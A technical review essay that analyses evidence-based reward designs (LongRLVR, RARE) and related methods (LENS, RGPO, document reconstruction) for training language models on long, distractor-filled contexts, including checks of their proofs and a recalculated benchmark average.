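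Assumption 1 also leaves out distractors. The expected reward depends only on the required passages, so selecting the whole document, including misleading passages, scores as well as selecting only the required ones. In practice, misleading passages lower accuracy, so an answer reward would discourage the model from selecting them, but neither proposition describes that part of learning. The additive evidence reward in Proposition 2 doesn't penalize extra passages either, which is why Chen and colleagues train with an F-score instead. The reward they train with therefore differs from the one they analyze. Most of it also depends on a correct answer, so only the small unconditional part avoids the problem in Proposition 1.

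Chen and colleagues also state the upper bound in Proposition 1 for models that may select passages in related groups, but their proof is valid only if the model selects passages independently. The proof uses the overall probability that the other passages are present instead of the probability that they are present when the model selects passage j. Suppose a question requires two passages, and the model selects both with probability 0.1 and otherwise selects neither. The stated bound is 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009, but the true gradient is 0.09. Chen and colleagues note that selecting related passages together strengthens the evidence reward's gradient, but it also strengthens the answer reward's gradient. With an evidence weight of 0.5 per passage, the two gradients in this example are equal.

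A model that understands the question probably selects related passages together, so the example with four independent passages is close to a worst case. But the example has some empirical support, because Chen and colleagues observed that recall soon stopped improving when they trained with answer rewards alone.

Finally, the propositions give each passage a separate logit, whereas a language model writes passage numbers as text, using parameters that it shares across all questions. Practice on questions that require one passage could therefore improve its selection on questions that require four. The model also still has the whole context when it answers, so it can use a passage that it never listed. The answer reward then trains it to read that passage but not to list it.

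### Faster learning and the best policy

In the four-passage example, both rewards favor the same final policy, selecting all four passages. The answer reward's gradient is small but positive, so training would eventually reach that policy even without an evidence reward. The propositions therefore concern the speed of learning and don't show that an evidence reward leads to a better final policy.

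How fast a model learns still matters, because real training stops early. Chen and colleagues train on 46,000 questions once, in about 90 batches of 512, so a signal that needs thousands of updates to take effect would be of little use in their run.

An evidence reward can also require more computation per update. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tests step rewards in mathematics by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a fixed limit of 12.25 million generated tokens. One type of step reward requires the model to continue from partial solutions. These continuations use 91% of the tokens, so the limit allows only 50 updates, compared with 584 for the outcome reward. An evidence reward that checks a list of passage numbers against a key needs no continuations, so it compares much more favorably with the outcome reward. Using a judge model to read every rollout does add computation.

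Outside the idealized example, an added reward can also change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this can't happen. Their safe bonuses come from a potential, Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text it has written so far. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is:

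bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ determines how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one, and γ = 1 means no discounting. Ng and colleagues proved that adding a bonus of this form preserves the best policy. Without further knowledge of the task, no other form of bonus is guaranteed to do so.

Klassen (2016), a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the danger with a bicycle. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction, riding in circles becomes better than reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. A potential-based bonus prevents this by subtracting the added points whenever the bicycle moves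 away from the goal.

The proof uses the fact that, without discounting, the bonuses along a path add and subtract each intermediate potential once, leaving only the potentials at the start and the end. The potential at the end is zero, so every path from the same starting point has the same total bonus. With or without discounting, the bonus lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

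A potential-based bonus for evidence would reward the model for selecting a useful passage and subtract the same amount by the end of the response. All rollouts for a question would then have the same total bonus, which GRPO would remove by subtracting the group's mean reward. The bonus would therefore have no effect in plain GRPO, which gives each rollout one total reward. It could help only an algorithm that gives separate credit to different parts of a response.

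An ordinary evidence reward does have an effect because the model keeps it, but this also means it can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy answers 60% of questions correctly and always selects perfect evidence, while another answers 70% correctly with an average evidence score of 0.6. If the evidence reward has a weight of 0.5, the first policy's total reward is 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1, and the second's is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.0. Training would favor the less accurate policy, as it would at any weight above 0.25.

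Making most of the evidence reward depend on a correct answer doesn't necessarily help. With Chen and colleagues' settings, and an evidence score of 0.6 on every question for the second policy, the less accurate policy still gets the higher total reward, 1.24 compared with about 1.14.

The conflict arises only if the model can't achieve both the higher accuracy and the perfect evidence score. That could happen when the key omits a passage that is easier to use than the marked one, or when the model reasons better with more background than the key allows. Assumption 1 rules out both cases, since under it only the marked passages raise the answer reward. A designer who doubts the key could use the evidence reward early in training and then remove it completely. Shrinking it would not be enough, since GRPO's rescaling can restore even a small evidence reward to full size.

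### Remedies without an evidence reward

Other methods try to overcome weak answer signals without paying for evidence. One is to make correct answers more common by changing the prompt. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Noise, More Voice*, propose the Less Noise Sampling Framework (LENS), which deletes a few words or symbols from prompts that the model usually fails on. For each token in the prompt, LENS compares the log-probability under the current model with that under the reference copy:

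interference score = |log P(token | current model) − log P(token | reference model)|

LENS removes the 1–5% of tokens with the highest scores, and the model tries the shortened prompt. If the model succeeds more often than it did on the original prompt, LENS replaces some of the failed responses with correct ones from the shortened prompt and trains the model to give them to the original prompt. A cleaner context could in principle help a great deal. In the four-passage example, raising each selection probability from 0.1 to 0.5 would increase the chance of selecting a complete set from 0.0001 to 0.0625.

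Across seven mathematics benchmarks, LENS raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 44.4 with GRPO to 49.2, and that of Qwen3-8B-Base from 49.5 to 53.4. But most of the benefit may come from making extra attempts. On Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO scored 30.5 and LENS scored 33.4. Sampling again from the unchanged prompt and keeping the successes scored 32.4, and removing random tokens scored 32.1, so choosing which tokens to delete accounts for only about one of the three points gained.

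LENS also reached GRPO's best accuracy in about 1.6 times fewer updates, but each update took 1.27 to 1.62 times as long, so it saved much less time overall, and possibly almost none. The training prompts were mathematics problems of at most 512 tokens, and LENS mostly removed formatting symbols and stock words such as "Let" and "Given". The experiments don't show whether it would work on long documents, where deleting 5% of the tokens would leave most distractors in place.

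A different approach is to train the model on a task that requires the whole document. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove between two and eight paragraphs from a document, shuffle them and ask the model to put each one back in its place. The original document supplies the correct order, so no one has to write questions or mark evidence. If the model uses every removed paragraph exactly once, its reward is the fraction it places correctly.

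This partial credit addresses the same problem as Proposition 2. With eight missing paragraphs, a random guess gets the whole order right only once in 40,320 times, but it places one paragraph correctly on average. When Xiao and colleagues rewarded only perfect orders, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M did much worse on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tests, than it had with partial credit. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct did about as well with either reward. LLaMA may have been able to learn from the strict reward early on because training began with two missing paragraphs, where a random guess is right half the time. But Qwen had the same easy start, so the value of partial credit evidently depends on the model.

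The benefits for answering questions also varied by model. After reconstruction training on 14,000 documents, the Qwen model scored 68.3 on RULER's question-answering tasks, compared with 64.5 after supervised training on the 46,000 questions that Chen and colleagues had prepared. LLaMA did better with supervised training, scoring 64.7 compared with 61.2 for reconstruction. Chen and colleagues reported scores of 65.0 for the untrained Qwen model and 62.8 for untrained LLaMA. If the two groups tested in the same way, reconstruction raised Qwen's score by about three points and slightly lowered LLaMA's. Qwen's score after reconstruction was still well below the 78.7 that Chen and colleagues report for the same model with their evidence reward.

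*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO; Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) gives the model part of a worked solution as a hint when it repeatedly fails on a problem. After each pass through the training data, RGPO reveals one more segment of the solution if every attempt failed, and hides one if any attempt succeeded. It accepts a hinted response only if that response scores higher than all the unhinted ones. It then trains the model to produce the accepted response without the hint, so that the model doesn't come to depend on hints.

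Phan and colleagues show that replacing some ordinary attempts with hinted ones raises the chance of at least one success whenever a hinted attempt is more likely to succeed than an ordinary one. Their method could also apply to selecting evidence, although they didn't test this. In the four-passage example, a hint that names three of the passages would raise an attempt's chance of success from 0.01% to 10%. Giving the hint in four of eight attempts would raise the chance of at least one success from 0.08% to 34%.

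They also prove a result about learning speed, as Chen and colleagues' propositions do. In a simplified model with sufficiently strong hints, the expected time to reach a given success rate grows with log(1/p₀), where p₀ is the initial chance of success. Without hints, it grows at least in proportion to 1/p₀. If p₀ is ten times smaller, learning therefore takes at least about ten times as long without hints, but only a fixed amount longer with them.

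In a simulation with deliberately flawed reference solutions, a model trained with GRPO solved none of the hard problems after three passes through the data, while one trained with RGPO solved 99.5%. A model trained directly on the reference solutions solved only 12.8%, because it also learned their errors. Another model always saw the full solution, including the answer, and its accuracy fell to 1%, the level expected by chance, when Phan and colleagues removed the solution.

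The gains on real problems were smaller. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 19.7 on four mathematics benchmarks with GRPO and 26.8 with RGPO. On three tests outside mathematics, the average rose from 28.3 to 32.2. RGPO requires a worked solution for every problem, which may take as much work as marking the useful passages. It also checks only the answers in hinted responses. If a hint reveals the answer, a response that copies it can pass, and the algorithm will then train the model to give that answer without the reasoning or evidence for it.

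## The Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE) training experiments

RARE also trains models with hints, but it uses them differently from RGPO. Lee and colleagues place a hint in the context, often among distractors, and reward the model for finding it. They trained three of the open-weight models from NoisyBench: Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B (below, the 4B, 8B and 30B models). They tested each model with three types of distractor. RARE had the highest average in all nine comparisons, but one of those averages is wrong, and the largest improvement over an outcome reward depends on it. RARE scores about two points higher than the outcome reward alone, averaged over every dataset and model.

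### From a question to a reward

The training set, NoisyInstruct, takes its questions and answers from a collection NVIDIA used to train its Nemotron Nano 2 model. They cover mathematics, programming, science, conversation, safety and several languages. Each example contains a question, either alone or with a hint, distractors, or both. The random documents come from Natural Questions, a set of search queries paired with Wikipedia pages, and the random chats come from the NVIDIA collection. A language model wrote the hard negatives using the same procedure as for NoisyBench.

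A language model also wrote hints for questions that had no reference text, and these hints served as the gold references. The model was instructed to write each hint as a Wikipedia-style document that gives useful background for the user's last question, and not to state the answer.

Lee and colleagues describe a filter in which Gemini-2.5-Pro removes any hint that contains the correct answer or makes the question trivial. The filtering prompt they print instead gives the model a question, its answer and a hint, and tells the model to accept the hint only if a person could confidently derive the answer from it. Together, these criteria leave a narrow range of acceptable hints, which must be sufficient to derive the answer without making the question trivial.

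One of their sample hints comes close to giving the answer. The problem is to find a + b + c + d, where y = ax + b and y = cx + d are the two lines through (2, −12) tangent to the parabola y = x² + 4x + 2. The hint explains that a tangent meets the parabola exactly once, so a discriminant must be zero. It also gives each intercept in terms of its slope, shows that a + b + c + d depends only on the sum of the slopes, and suggests using Vieta's formulas to find the sum of the slopes. The model only has to write down m² − 16m − 40 = 0, read off 16 as the sum of the slopes, and calculate −24 − 16 = −40.

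The hint doesn't contain −40, so it doesn't leak the answer directly, but it is more like a worked solution than evidence. A model that can solve the tangent problem could write most of the hint without reading it, whereas it might not know the fact in the sentence about Dell's rank. So for mathematics questions, a match with the gold reference is a weak sign that the model found anything in its context.

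During training, the model marks its extract with a pair of reference tags, and the judge model's 1 or 0 for that span is the evidence reward. The model also earns a reward for a correct final answer and one for valid formatting:

total reward = answer reward + format reward + evidence reward

Lee and colleagues don't report the weights of the three terms. As the Dell example showed, these weights determine whether training encourages a lucky guess or discourages a good quotation that precedes a wrong answer. GRPO turns the weighted totals into advantages, with three rollouts per question and 32 questions per batch. The published training curves cover about 140 steps, or about 4,480 questions at 32 per step. This suggests one pass through the smallest version of NoisyInstruct, which has 4,500 examples, while the largest has 4.5 million.

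### What the published prompts and examples leave open

The comparison between the span and the gold reference is central to RARE, but Lee and colleagues do not include a prompt for it. The only prompt they provide for judging model outputs is for grading final answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer is correct if it contains all the important information in the target and contradicts none of it. For example, if the target is "Malia and Sasha", "Malia" alone is incorrect.

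That rule would be very strict for evidence, because a hint can be several hundred words long and a model that copied only the most useful sentence would get no reward. A looser rule might accept any sentence from the hint, or a span that contains the hint along with several distractors. The strict and looser rules would give quite different rewards, and the paper's description could fit either.

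It is also unclear how RARE handles examples without a hint. If every rollout for such an example gets an evidence reward of zero, the reward has no effect, since GRPO subtracts the group's mean. But if the judge compares the span with a hint that was never in the context, the model earns the reward by recalling background knowledge, which is the opposite of what RARE should teach.

Lee and colleagues print only one RARE output, in which the model is asked for the expected value of a measurement on a quantum particle. The model calculates the correct answer, −0.7, and then writes its reference span, which summarizes the calculation and repeats the answer at the end. This response doesn't show the model finding evidence, because the span came too late to help it reach the answer and the span's contents appear to come from the model's own work.

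Lee and colleagues also argue that models trained with an outcome reward often receive it without filtering out the noise, and they cite an appendix in support. The relevant example there is a physics question about how Maxwell's equations would change if isolated magnetic poles existed. The model names one affected equation, but the correct answer names two, so the response would receive an answer reward of zero. The example therefore doesn't show a distracted model being rewarded. Such cases surely occur, but Lee and colleagues don't present one or report how common they are.

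### The nine comparisons

Lee and colleagues compare RARE with three alternatives. The first is Corpus-in-Context prompting, which adds instructions for finding and using information in a long prompt. The second is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate given responses containing the answer and the reference text. The third is reinforcement learning with the answer and format rewards but no evidence reward.

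The table gives the harmonic mean of scores on the eleven NoisyBench datasets. The last two columns show how much RARE improves on the outcome reward, first in the harmonic mean and then in the arithmetic mean. The two RARE averages marked with an asterisk are recalculated from the individual scores and replace the printed values of 55.5 and 23.9.

| Model | Distractors | No training | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome reward + RARE | Added by RARE, harmonic | Added by RARE, arithmetic |
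|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Random documents | 35.7 | 34.8 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.6* | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| 4B | Random chat | 34.8 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 4B | Hard negatives | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 8B | Random documents | 11.6 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 24.4* | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| 8B | Random chat | 23.0 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| 8B | Hard negatives | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
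| 30B | Random documents | 45.5 | 45.6 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 30B | Random chat | 49.4 | 48.6 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 30B | Hard negatives | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The outcome reward raises the average in eight of the nine cases, a better result than the paper's abstract suggests in saying that such training fails to ensure robustness. With hard negatives, it raises the 4B model's average from 24.6 to 31.5 and the 8B model's from 6.3 to 23.4, and RARE adds only about two more points to each. RARE adds more than the outcome reward in four cases: the 4B model with random documents, the 8B model with random chat, and the 30B model with random documents and with hard negatives. In the last case, the outcome reward adds 0.7 points and RARE another 2.1.

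Prompting makes little difference in most cases, although it slightly improves the 4B and 30B averages with hard negatives. Lee and colleagues also tried three methods (GEPA, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE) that use another model, Gemini-3, to improve the prompt or build up a store of advice for the model. These brought little improvement either. Lee and colleagues suggest that such methods sometimes discard information the task needs.

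Supervised fine-tuning lowers the harmonic mean of the scores in eight cases, often severely. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. In one of the eight cases, the 8B model with random documents, the harmonic mean falls from 11.6 to 8.9 because the TauBench retail score falls from 1.7 to 1.1, but the arithmetic mean rises from 36.2 to 41.3. The 4B and 30B models score lower on most of the datasets, and their averages fall with either mean.

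The poor results from fine-tuning show that learning to write out reference text isn't enough to make a model robust. But they don't isolate the effect of rewarding that text, because fine-tuning and reward-based training differ in many other ways. In one published example, the fine-tuned model's output describes the documents as probably irrelevant and doesn't use them, but still includes a made-up fact about a Thai student to justify a stereotyped answer.

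### The miscalculated average

The average of 55.5 for the 4B model with random documents would be a gain of 55% over no training. The individual scores that Lee and colleagues report for that case are:

| Dataset | Outcome reward | Outcome reward + RARE |
|---|---|---|
| SealQA | 33.3 | 37.6 |
| MultihopRAG | 68.3 | 72.4 |
| MuSiQue | 58.6 | 63.2 |
| BBEH-Mini | 15.9 | 33.4 |
| AIME25 | 27.7 | 28.8 |
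| GPQA-Diamond | 31.1 | 32.5 |
| Self-Awareness | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Survival-Instinct | 48.5 | 50.4 |
| BBQ | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| TauBench retail | 41.2 | 39.5 |
| TauBench airline | 39.5 | 40.5 |

The reciprocals of the RARE scores sum to 0.2464, so their harmonic mean is 11 / 0.2464, or 44.6, which is 25% higher than with no training. The printed average can't be right, because it is larger than the arithmetic mean of the same scores, 51.0, and a harmonic mean never is.

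A single mistyped score can't explain the error either. AIME25 has the lowest score and therefore the most influence on the harmonic mean, but even a score of 100 there would raise the average only to 49.6. Unless several scores are wrong, the mistake is in the average itself. The printed average for the 8B model with random documents is also slightly off, but it is too low, at 23.9 when its scores give 24.4.

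The ICLR 2026 conference lists a retitled version of the paper, subtitled *How Test-Time Reasoning Fails with Contextual Distractors*. Its abstract makes the same claims about RARE and mentions no correction. In January, Lee and colleagues promised to release their code soon. There doesn't seem to be an independent replication yet.

Even the corrected gain for the 4B model depends mostly on BBEH-Mini. If RARE had left that score at 15.9, the average would be 39.4, only 1.2 points above the outcome reward's. The BBEH-Mini score of 33.4 is also surprisingly high, since the same trained model scores 21.8 with random chat and 22.3 with hard negatives.

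Both of the 8B model's 4.9-point gains depend heavily on TauBench retail, where its scores are very low. With random documents, RARE raises the retail score from 3.5 to 5.4, and without that change the average would rise by only 0.5 points. With random chat, RARE raises the retail score from 5.4 to 7.8, and without that change the average would rise by 1.7 points.

The arithmetic mean is therefore a better guide to the typical effect. Across all 99 pairs of scores (three models, three types of distractor and eleven datasets), RARE scores an average of 2.3 points higher than the outcome reward, a much smaller gain than the headline figure. The improvement is fairly broad, with RARE scoring higher in 73 pairs, lower in 22 and the same in 4.

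### Where RARE helps

In the scores from Lee and colleagues, RARE's benefits are not largest on the retrieval tasks, the ones whose context contains useful passages. They should be if RARE worked mainly by teaching models to find such passages. The table gives the points that RARE adds to the outcome reward, averaged over all three types of distractor.

| Type of task | 4B | 8B | 30B | All three models |
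|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 5.1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Reasoning | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Alignment | 1.3 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Tool use | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Only the 4B model improves substantially on retrieval. With hard negatives, the 8B model scores lower with RARE on all three retrieval datasets: SealQA falls from 26.9 to 22.8, MultihopRAG from 47.0 to 45.0 and MuSiQue from 34.3 to 30.3. The 30B model also scores lower on all three with random chat, though by no more than 1.7 points. The average gain across the three models is just 0.3 points on retrieval with hard negatives, the setting that most resembles the Dell question.

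The training data may explain part of this. Lee and colleagues list mathematics, programming, science, conversation, safety and multilingual tasks in NoisyInstruct, and their sample hints are explanations of a method. MuSiQue instead requires a model to connect facts from separate passages, and training to recognize one helpful explanation may not improve that skill.

The largest gains are on alignment tasks, especially BBQ, where replacing the outcome reward with RARE raises the 8B model's score from 45.0 to 64.0 with random documents and from 58.1 to 69.3 with hard negatives. Part of the first gain makes up for damage from the outcome reward, since the untrained model scores 52.6. But an evidence reward could plausibly help on BBQ. In the examples that Lee and colleagues print, the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information, and an untrained model tends to guess from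 a stereotype. A model used to looking for supporting text would be more likely to notice that there isn't any. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and prompting (65.0) and supervised fine-tuning (74.0) both beat RARE on BBQ with random documents.

### How much weight the comparisons can bear

RARE wins all nine comparisons, but these presumably come from only three pairs of training runs, each tested on three types of distractor. If RARE made no difference, it would win all three pairs by luck one time in eight, whereas it would win nine independent comparisons one time in 512. Lee and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds and no error bars. Reinforcement learning on small batches can vary noticeably from run to run, so the gains of 0.2 to 2 points for the 30B model could be partly or wholly chance. RARE's improvement across many datasets counts in its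 favor, but a single lucky run could also do slightly better on many datasets at once.

The small groups also put the outcome reward at a disadvantage, because all three rollouts in a group often earn the same answer reward. Suppose the model earns the answer reward in 10% of rollouts and, independently, the evidence reward in 10%. These rates are near the bottom of the range in the published curves. Ignoring the format reward, the outcome reward alone would distinguish between rollouts in 27% of groups, and the two rewards together would in 46%. With eight rollouts per group, the figure for the outcome reward alone would rise to 57%. Sampling more responses might therefore give some of the same benefit as RARE without any hints, although it would take more computation. A comparison using equal resources would have to include the work of writing the hints and judging the spans.

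The outcome-reward model might not write a reference span, since the published example of its output has none. In that case, the comparison combines two changes, because the RARE model both writes out the helpful information and earns a reward when that information is right. Restating the key facts might help a model by itself. A third run could separate the two effects by requiring the span and rewarding its format but not its contents.

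Lee and colleagues also name gpt-oss-20b as the training judge in the main text but gpt-oss-120b in the appendix. The discrepancy doesn't bias the comparison if both runs used the same judge, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which one it was, because a weaker judge could accept spans that a stronger one would reject.

Training prompts were limited to 4,096 tokens, while most of the test distractors are longer than 12,000. This makes the gains more impressive in one respect, since the training evidently carried over to longer contexts, but the short training prompts could also explain why the gains are modest. Training on longer prompts might produce a larger effect, or it might show that RARE works less well when a hint is harder to find.

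The untrained scores are harder to explain. Lee and colleagues report two sets of them, one in the benchmark results and one beside the training results. For the 8B model, the two are identical. For the other models, they differ by up to 11.7 points:

| Model | Distractors | Untrained, benchmark results | Untrained, training results | Outcome reward + RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Random documents | 45.2 | 35.7 | 44.6 |
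| 4B | Random chat | 46.5 | 34.8 | 40.8 |
| 4B | Hard negatives | 32.7 | 24.6 | 33.4 |
| 30B | Random documents | 49.9 | 45.5 | 47.6 |
| 30B | Random chat | 49.3 | 49.4 | 50.5 |
| 30B | Hard negatives | 35.0 | 41.6 | 44.4 |

After RARE training, the 4B model scores lower with random documents and with random chat than the untrained model does in the benchmark results. The scores differ most on AIME25. With random documents, the untrained model scores 60.0 in the benchmark results but 18.7 in the training results, and RARE raises the latter to only 28.8.

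The benchmark results are for the Thinking-2507 releases of the Qwen models, which Alibaba trained to reason at length. The training results are labeled only Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, though an appendix lists the trained models as Thinking-2507 too. Perhaps the training experiments used the earlier releases or allowed shorter responses. Either explanation would leave the comparison between the outcome reward and RARE valid, provided that all the training results come from the same setup. But if training only restores abilities that a different release or a longer response limit already provides, RARE is much less useful in practice than the gains suggest.

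### Does less distraction explain the gains?

Lee and colleagues attribute RARE's advantage to its effect on reasoning. By rewarding the use of the right source, RARE should give the model a specific incentive to stop following distractors, which an outcome reward doesn't provide. To support this, they plot the evidence reward, the outcome reward and the share of responses with distracted reasoning during training. With RARE, this share falls steadily while the outcome reward rises above the level reached without RARE.

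The plot is consistent with their explanation, and it rules out the possibility that the model learned to fill in the reference span without improving its answers. But it can't show that less distraction caused the better answers. Getting better at solving problems could instead have reduced distraction, because a better model has less need to search irrelevant documents for help. Both could also result from something else that training changes, such as response length.

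Lee and colleagues also don't define how they decide that reasoning is distracted. If they used a judge model, it might have rated a response with a clearly marked reference as more focused than one that reasoned equally well without it. The fall in distraction would then partly reflect the new format. Removing the reference spans before judging the reasoning would make the measurement fairer.

The level of the evidence reward is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how many training examples can earn the reward. The plot's axis runs from about 0.1 to 0.4. If half of the examples have no hint and earn no evidence reward, 0.4 means that the model finds the hint in about 80% of the examples that contain one. If every example can earn the reward, the model still fails in most attempts at the end of training.

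A more direct test would compare the two trained models question by question. If RARE works by reducing distraction, its extra correct answers should come mainly from questions where the outcome-reward model followed a distractor, rather than questions where it ignored the distractors but reasoned badly. In that case, RARE's advantage should also mostly disappear when the distractors are deleted from the prompts, which the experimenters could test as well.

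Lee and colleagues found that training with RARE also improved scores on the clean version of NoisyBench, which bears on that second prediction. They credit the clean examples in NoisyInstruct and suggest that learning to ignore distractors helps a model interpret the original question. But a model that improves without distractors has become better at the tasks in general, and some of its gains under noise must come from that. The best measure of robustness would be the gap between clean and noisy scores, but the training results don't include the clean scores needed to compare this gap for the outcome reward and RARE.

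## Training experiments that check selected passages against a marked list

RARE needs a judge model to compare the model's evidence with the gold reference. LongRLVR, by Chen and colleagues, needs only a short program to compare the passage numbers the model lists with a marked list. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, the LongRLVR reward also improved long-document question answering far more than RARE improved retrieval.

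### The reward for a list of passages

The F-score combines precision (how much of the model's list is marked) with recall (how much of the marked evidence it lists):

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

At β = 1, precision and recall count equally. Chen and colleagues favor recall with β = 2, because one missing passage can make a question unanswerable. The evidence reward then depends partly on the answer:

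evidence reward = η × F + (1 − η) × answer reward × F

With η set to 0.1, a wrong answer earns only a tenth of F. The total reward is the answer reward plus the evidence reward.

The question about the Mehrikans has four marked passages, numbered 3, 29, 59 and 61. Suppose the model lists 3, 29 and 61 along with two unmarked passages. Its precision is 3/5 and its recall is 3/4, so F is 5 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (4 × 0.6 + 0.75), or 0.71. If the answer reward is 1 or 0, the response earns 1.71 with a right answer and 0.07 with a wrong one. Other lists would earn:

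| Passages listed | Precision | Recall | F | Total, right answer | Total, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four marked | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.10 |
| All four marked, one unmarked | 0.80 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| Three marked | 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 1.79 | 0.08 |
| Three marked, two unmarked | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 1.71 | 0.07 |
| Only unmarked passages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Leaving out one marked passage lowers the reward by 0.21 when the answer is right, while adding an unmarked one lowers it by only 0.05, so the model has some incentive to list doubtful passages.

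### How the training questions got their marked passages

Chen and colleagues started with about 51,000 books, scientific papers and code repositories, each 8,000 to 64,000 tokens long. They cut each document into 64 passages at sentence or line breaks, so each passage was roughly 125 to 1,000 tokens long. A clustering algorithm then grouped passages on similar subjects, and the researchers picked four groups per document at random.

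For each group, Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model than those being trained, wrote three candidate questions with answers and listed the passages each answer needed. The same model rated every candidate from 1 to 10 for clarity, correctness and the relevance of its evidence. Chen and colleagues kept the best candidate for each document only if it scored at least 9. About 46,000 questions remained, so roughly nine in ten documents produced a question that passed. This high rate may mean that the best of twelve candidates is usually very good, or that the model rates its own work generously.

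Before training each model, they also removed the questions it could already answer well from the full document, but they don't say how many were left. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count 18,870 questions in this data, which they use for comparison with their later design, *LongTraceRL*. The filter may explain the difference, though neither paper says so.

### Results for three models

Chen and colleagues compare LongRLVR with supervised fine-tuning and with outcome rewards, using the same questions for all three. They test on three benchmarks. RULER-QA consists of RULER's question-answering tasks, LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions about real documents, and LongReason scatters the facts of short reasoning problems through long texts.

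| Model | Benchmark | No training | Fine-tuning | Outcome reward | LongRLVR | Gain over outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | RULER-QA | 62.8 | 64.7 | 67.8 | 80.3 | 12.5 |
| | LongBench v2 | 30.4 | 31.2 | 32.4 | 36.2 | 3.8 |
| | LongReason | 49.3 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 53.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | RULER-QA | 65.0 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 78.7 | 11.8 |
| | LongBench v2 | 33.0 | 33.2 | 32.4 | 38.6 | 6.2 |
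| | LongReason | 66.5 | 67.4 | 69.3 | 79.2 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | RULER-QA | 75.2 | 72.2 | 73.2 | 88.9 | 15.7 |
| | LongBench v2 | 40.2 | 39.6 | 39.8 | 46.5 | 6.7 |
| | LongReason | 73.6 | 71.2 | 72.3 | 78.4 | 6.1 |

The paper's introduction measures the 14B model's gains from two different baselines. For RULER-QA, it reports a rise from 73.17, the score after outcome training, to 88.90. For LongBench v2 and LongReason, it starts from the untrained model's scores of 40.2 and 73.55. The abstract instead uses the outcome-trained score of 39.8 for LongBench v2. The choice of baseline makes little difference because outcome training lowered all three scores only slightly.

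The comparison is cleaner than the one for RARE in one respect, because the outcome-trained model evidently lists passages too. Chen and colleagues also measure how many of the marked ones it includes. The gain is therefore unlikely to come just from making the model name its evidence before it answers.

The results by length also suggest that the model became better at finding information. On RULER-QA, LongRLVR's average lead over outcome training grows from 10 points at 32,000 tokens to 12 at 64,000 and 18 at 128,000, twice the length of the longest training document. On LongReason, the lead does not clearly grow with length, averaging between 6 and 7.4 points at all three lengths.

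The individual gains on LongBench v2 are less certain. With 503 questions, a score near 40 has a standard error of about two points, and Chen and colleagues report no repeated training runs. But all nine comparisons favor LongRLVR, and the gains on RULER-QA are so large that ordinary variation probably doesn't explain them.

It is harder to tell how far the results depend on a weak baseline. Outcome training achieved little here, but *LoongRL* (Wang, 2026) reports gains of 23.5 and 21.1 points on multi-hop questions, which require several facts, for Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. That method relies on harder training questions and, according to Lin and colleagues, has no separate evidence reward. The benchmarks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the poor result for outcome training may partly reflect the questions Chen and colleagues used.

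### What happens when the reward changes

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-1M on the F-score alone, with no reward for right answers. Recall had stalled with the answer reward alone, but it did not stall here. The LongBench v2 score rose quickly, then fell later in training. Finding the right passages evidently helped the model at first, but nothing in the reward kept it from getting worse at answering.

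They also varied η and got the best results at 0.1. At η = 0, a group with no right answers gets no evidence reward, so the model learns nothing from it. At η = 0.1, the evidence reward in such a group is small, but GRPO rescales it to full size, which probably explains why 0.1 is enough. At η = 1, evidence earns the same reward whether or not the answer is right, and performance was again lower. Values of β above or below 2 also did worse.

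All of these tests used LongBench v2, and Chen and colleagues kept the settings that scored best on it. This may slightly inflate their main results on that benchmark, but it should affect results on the other two less.

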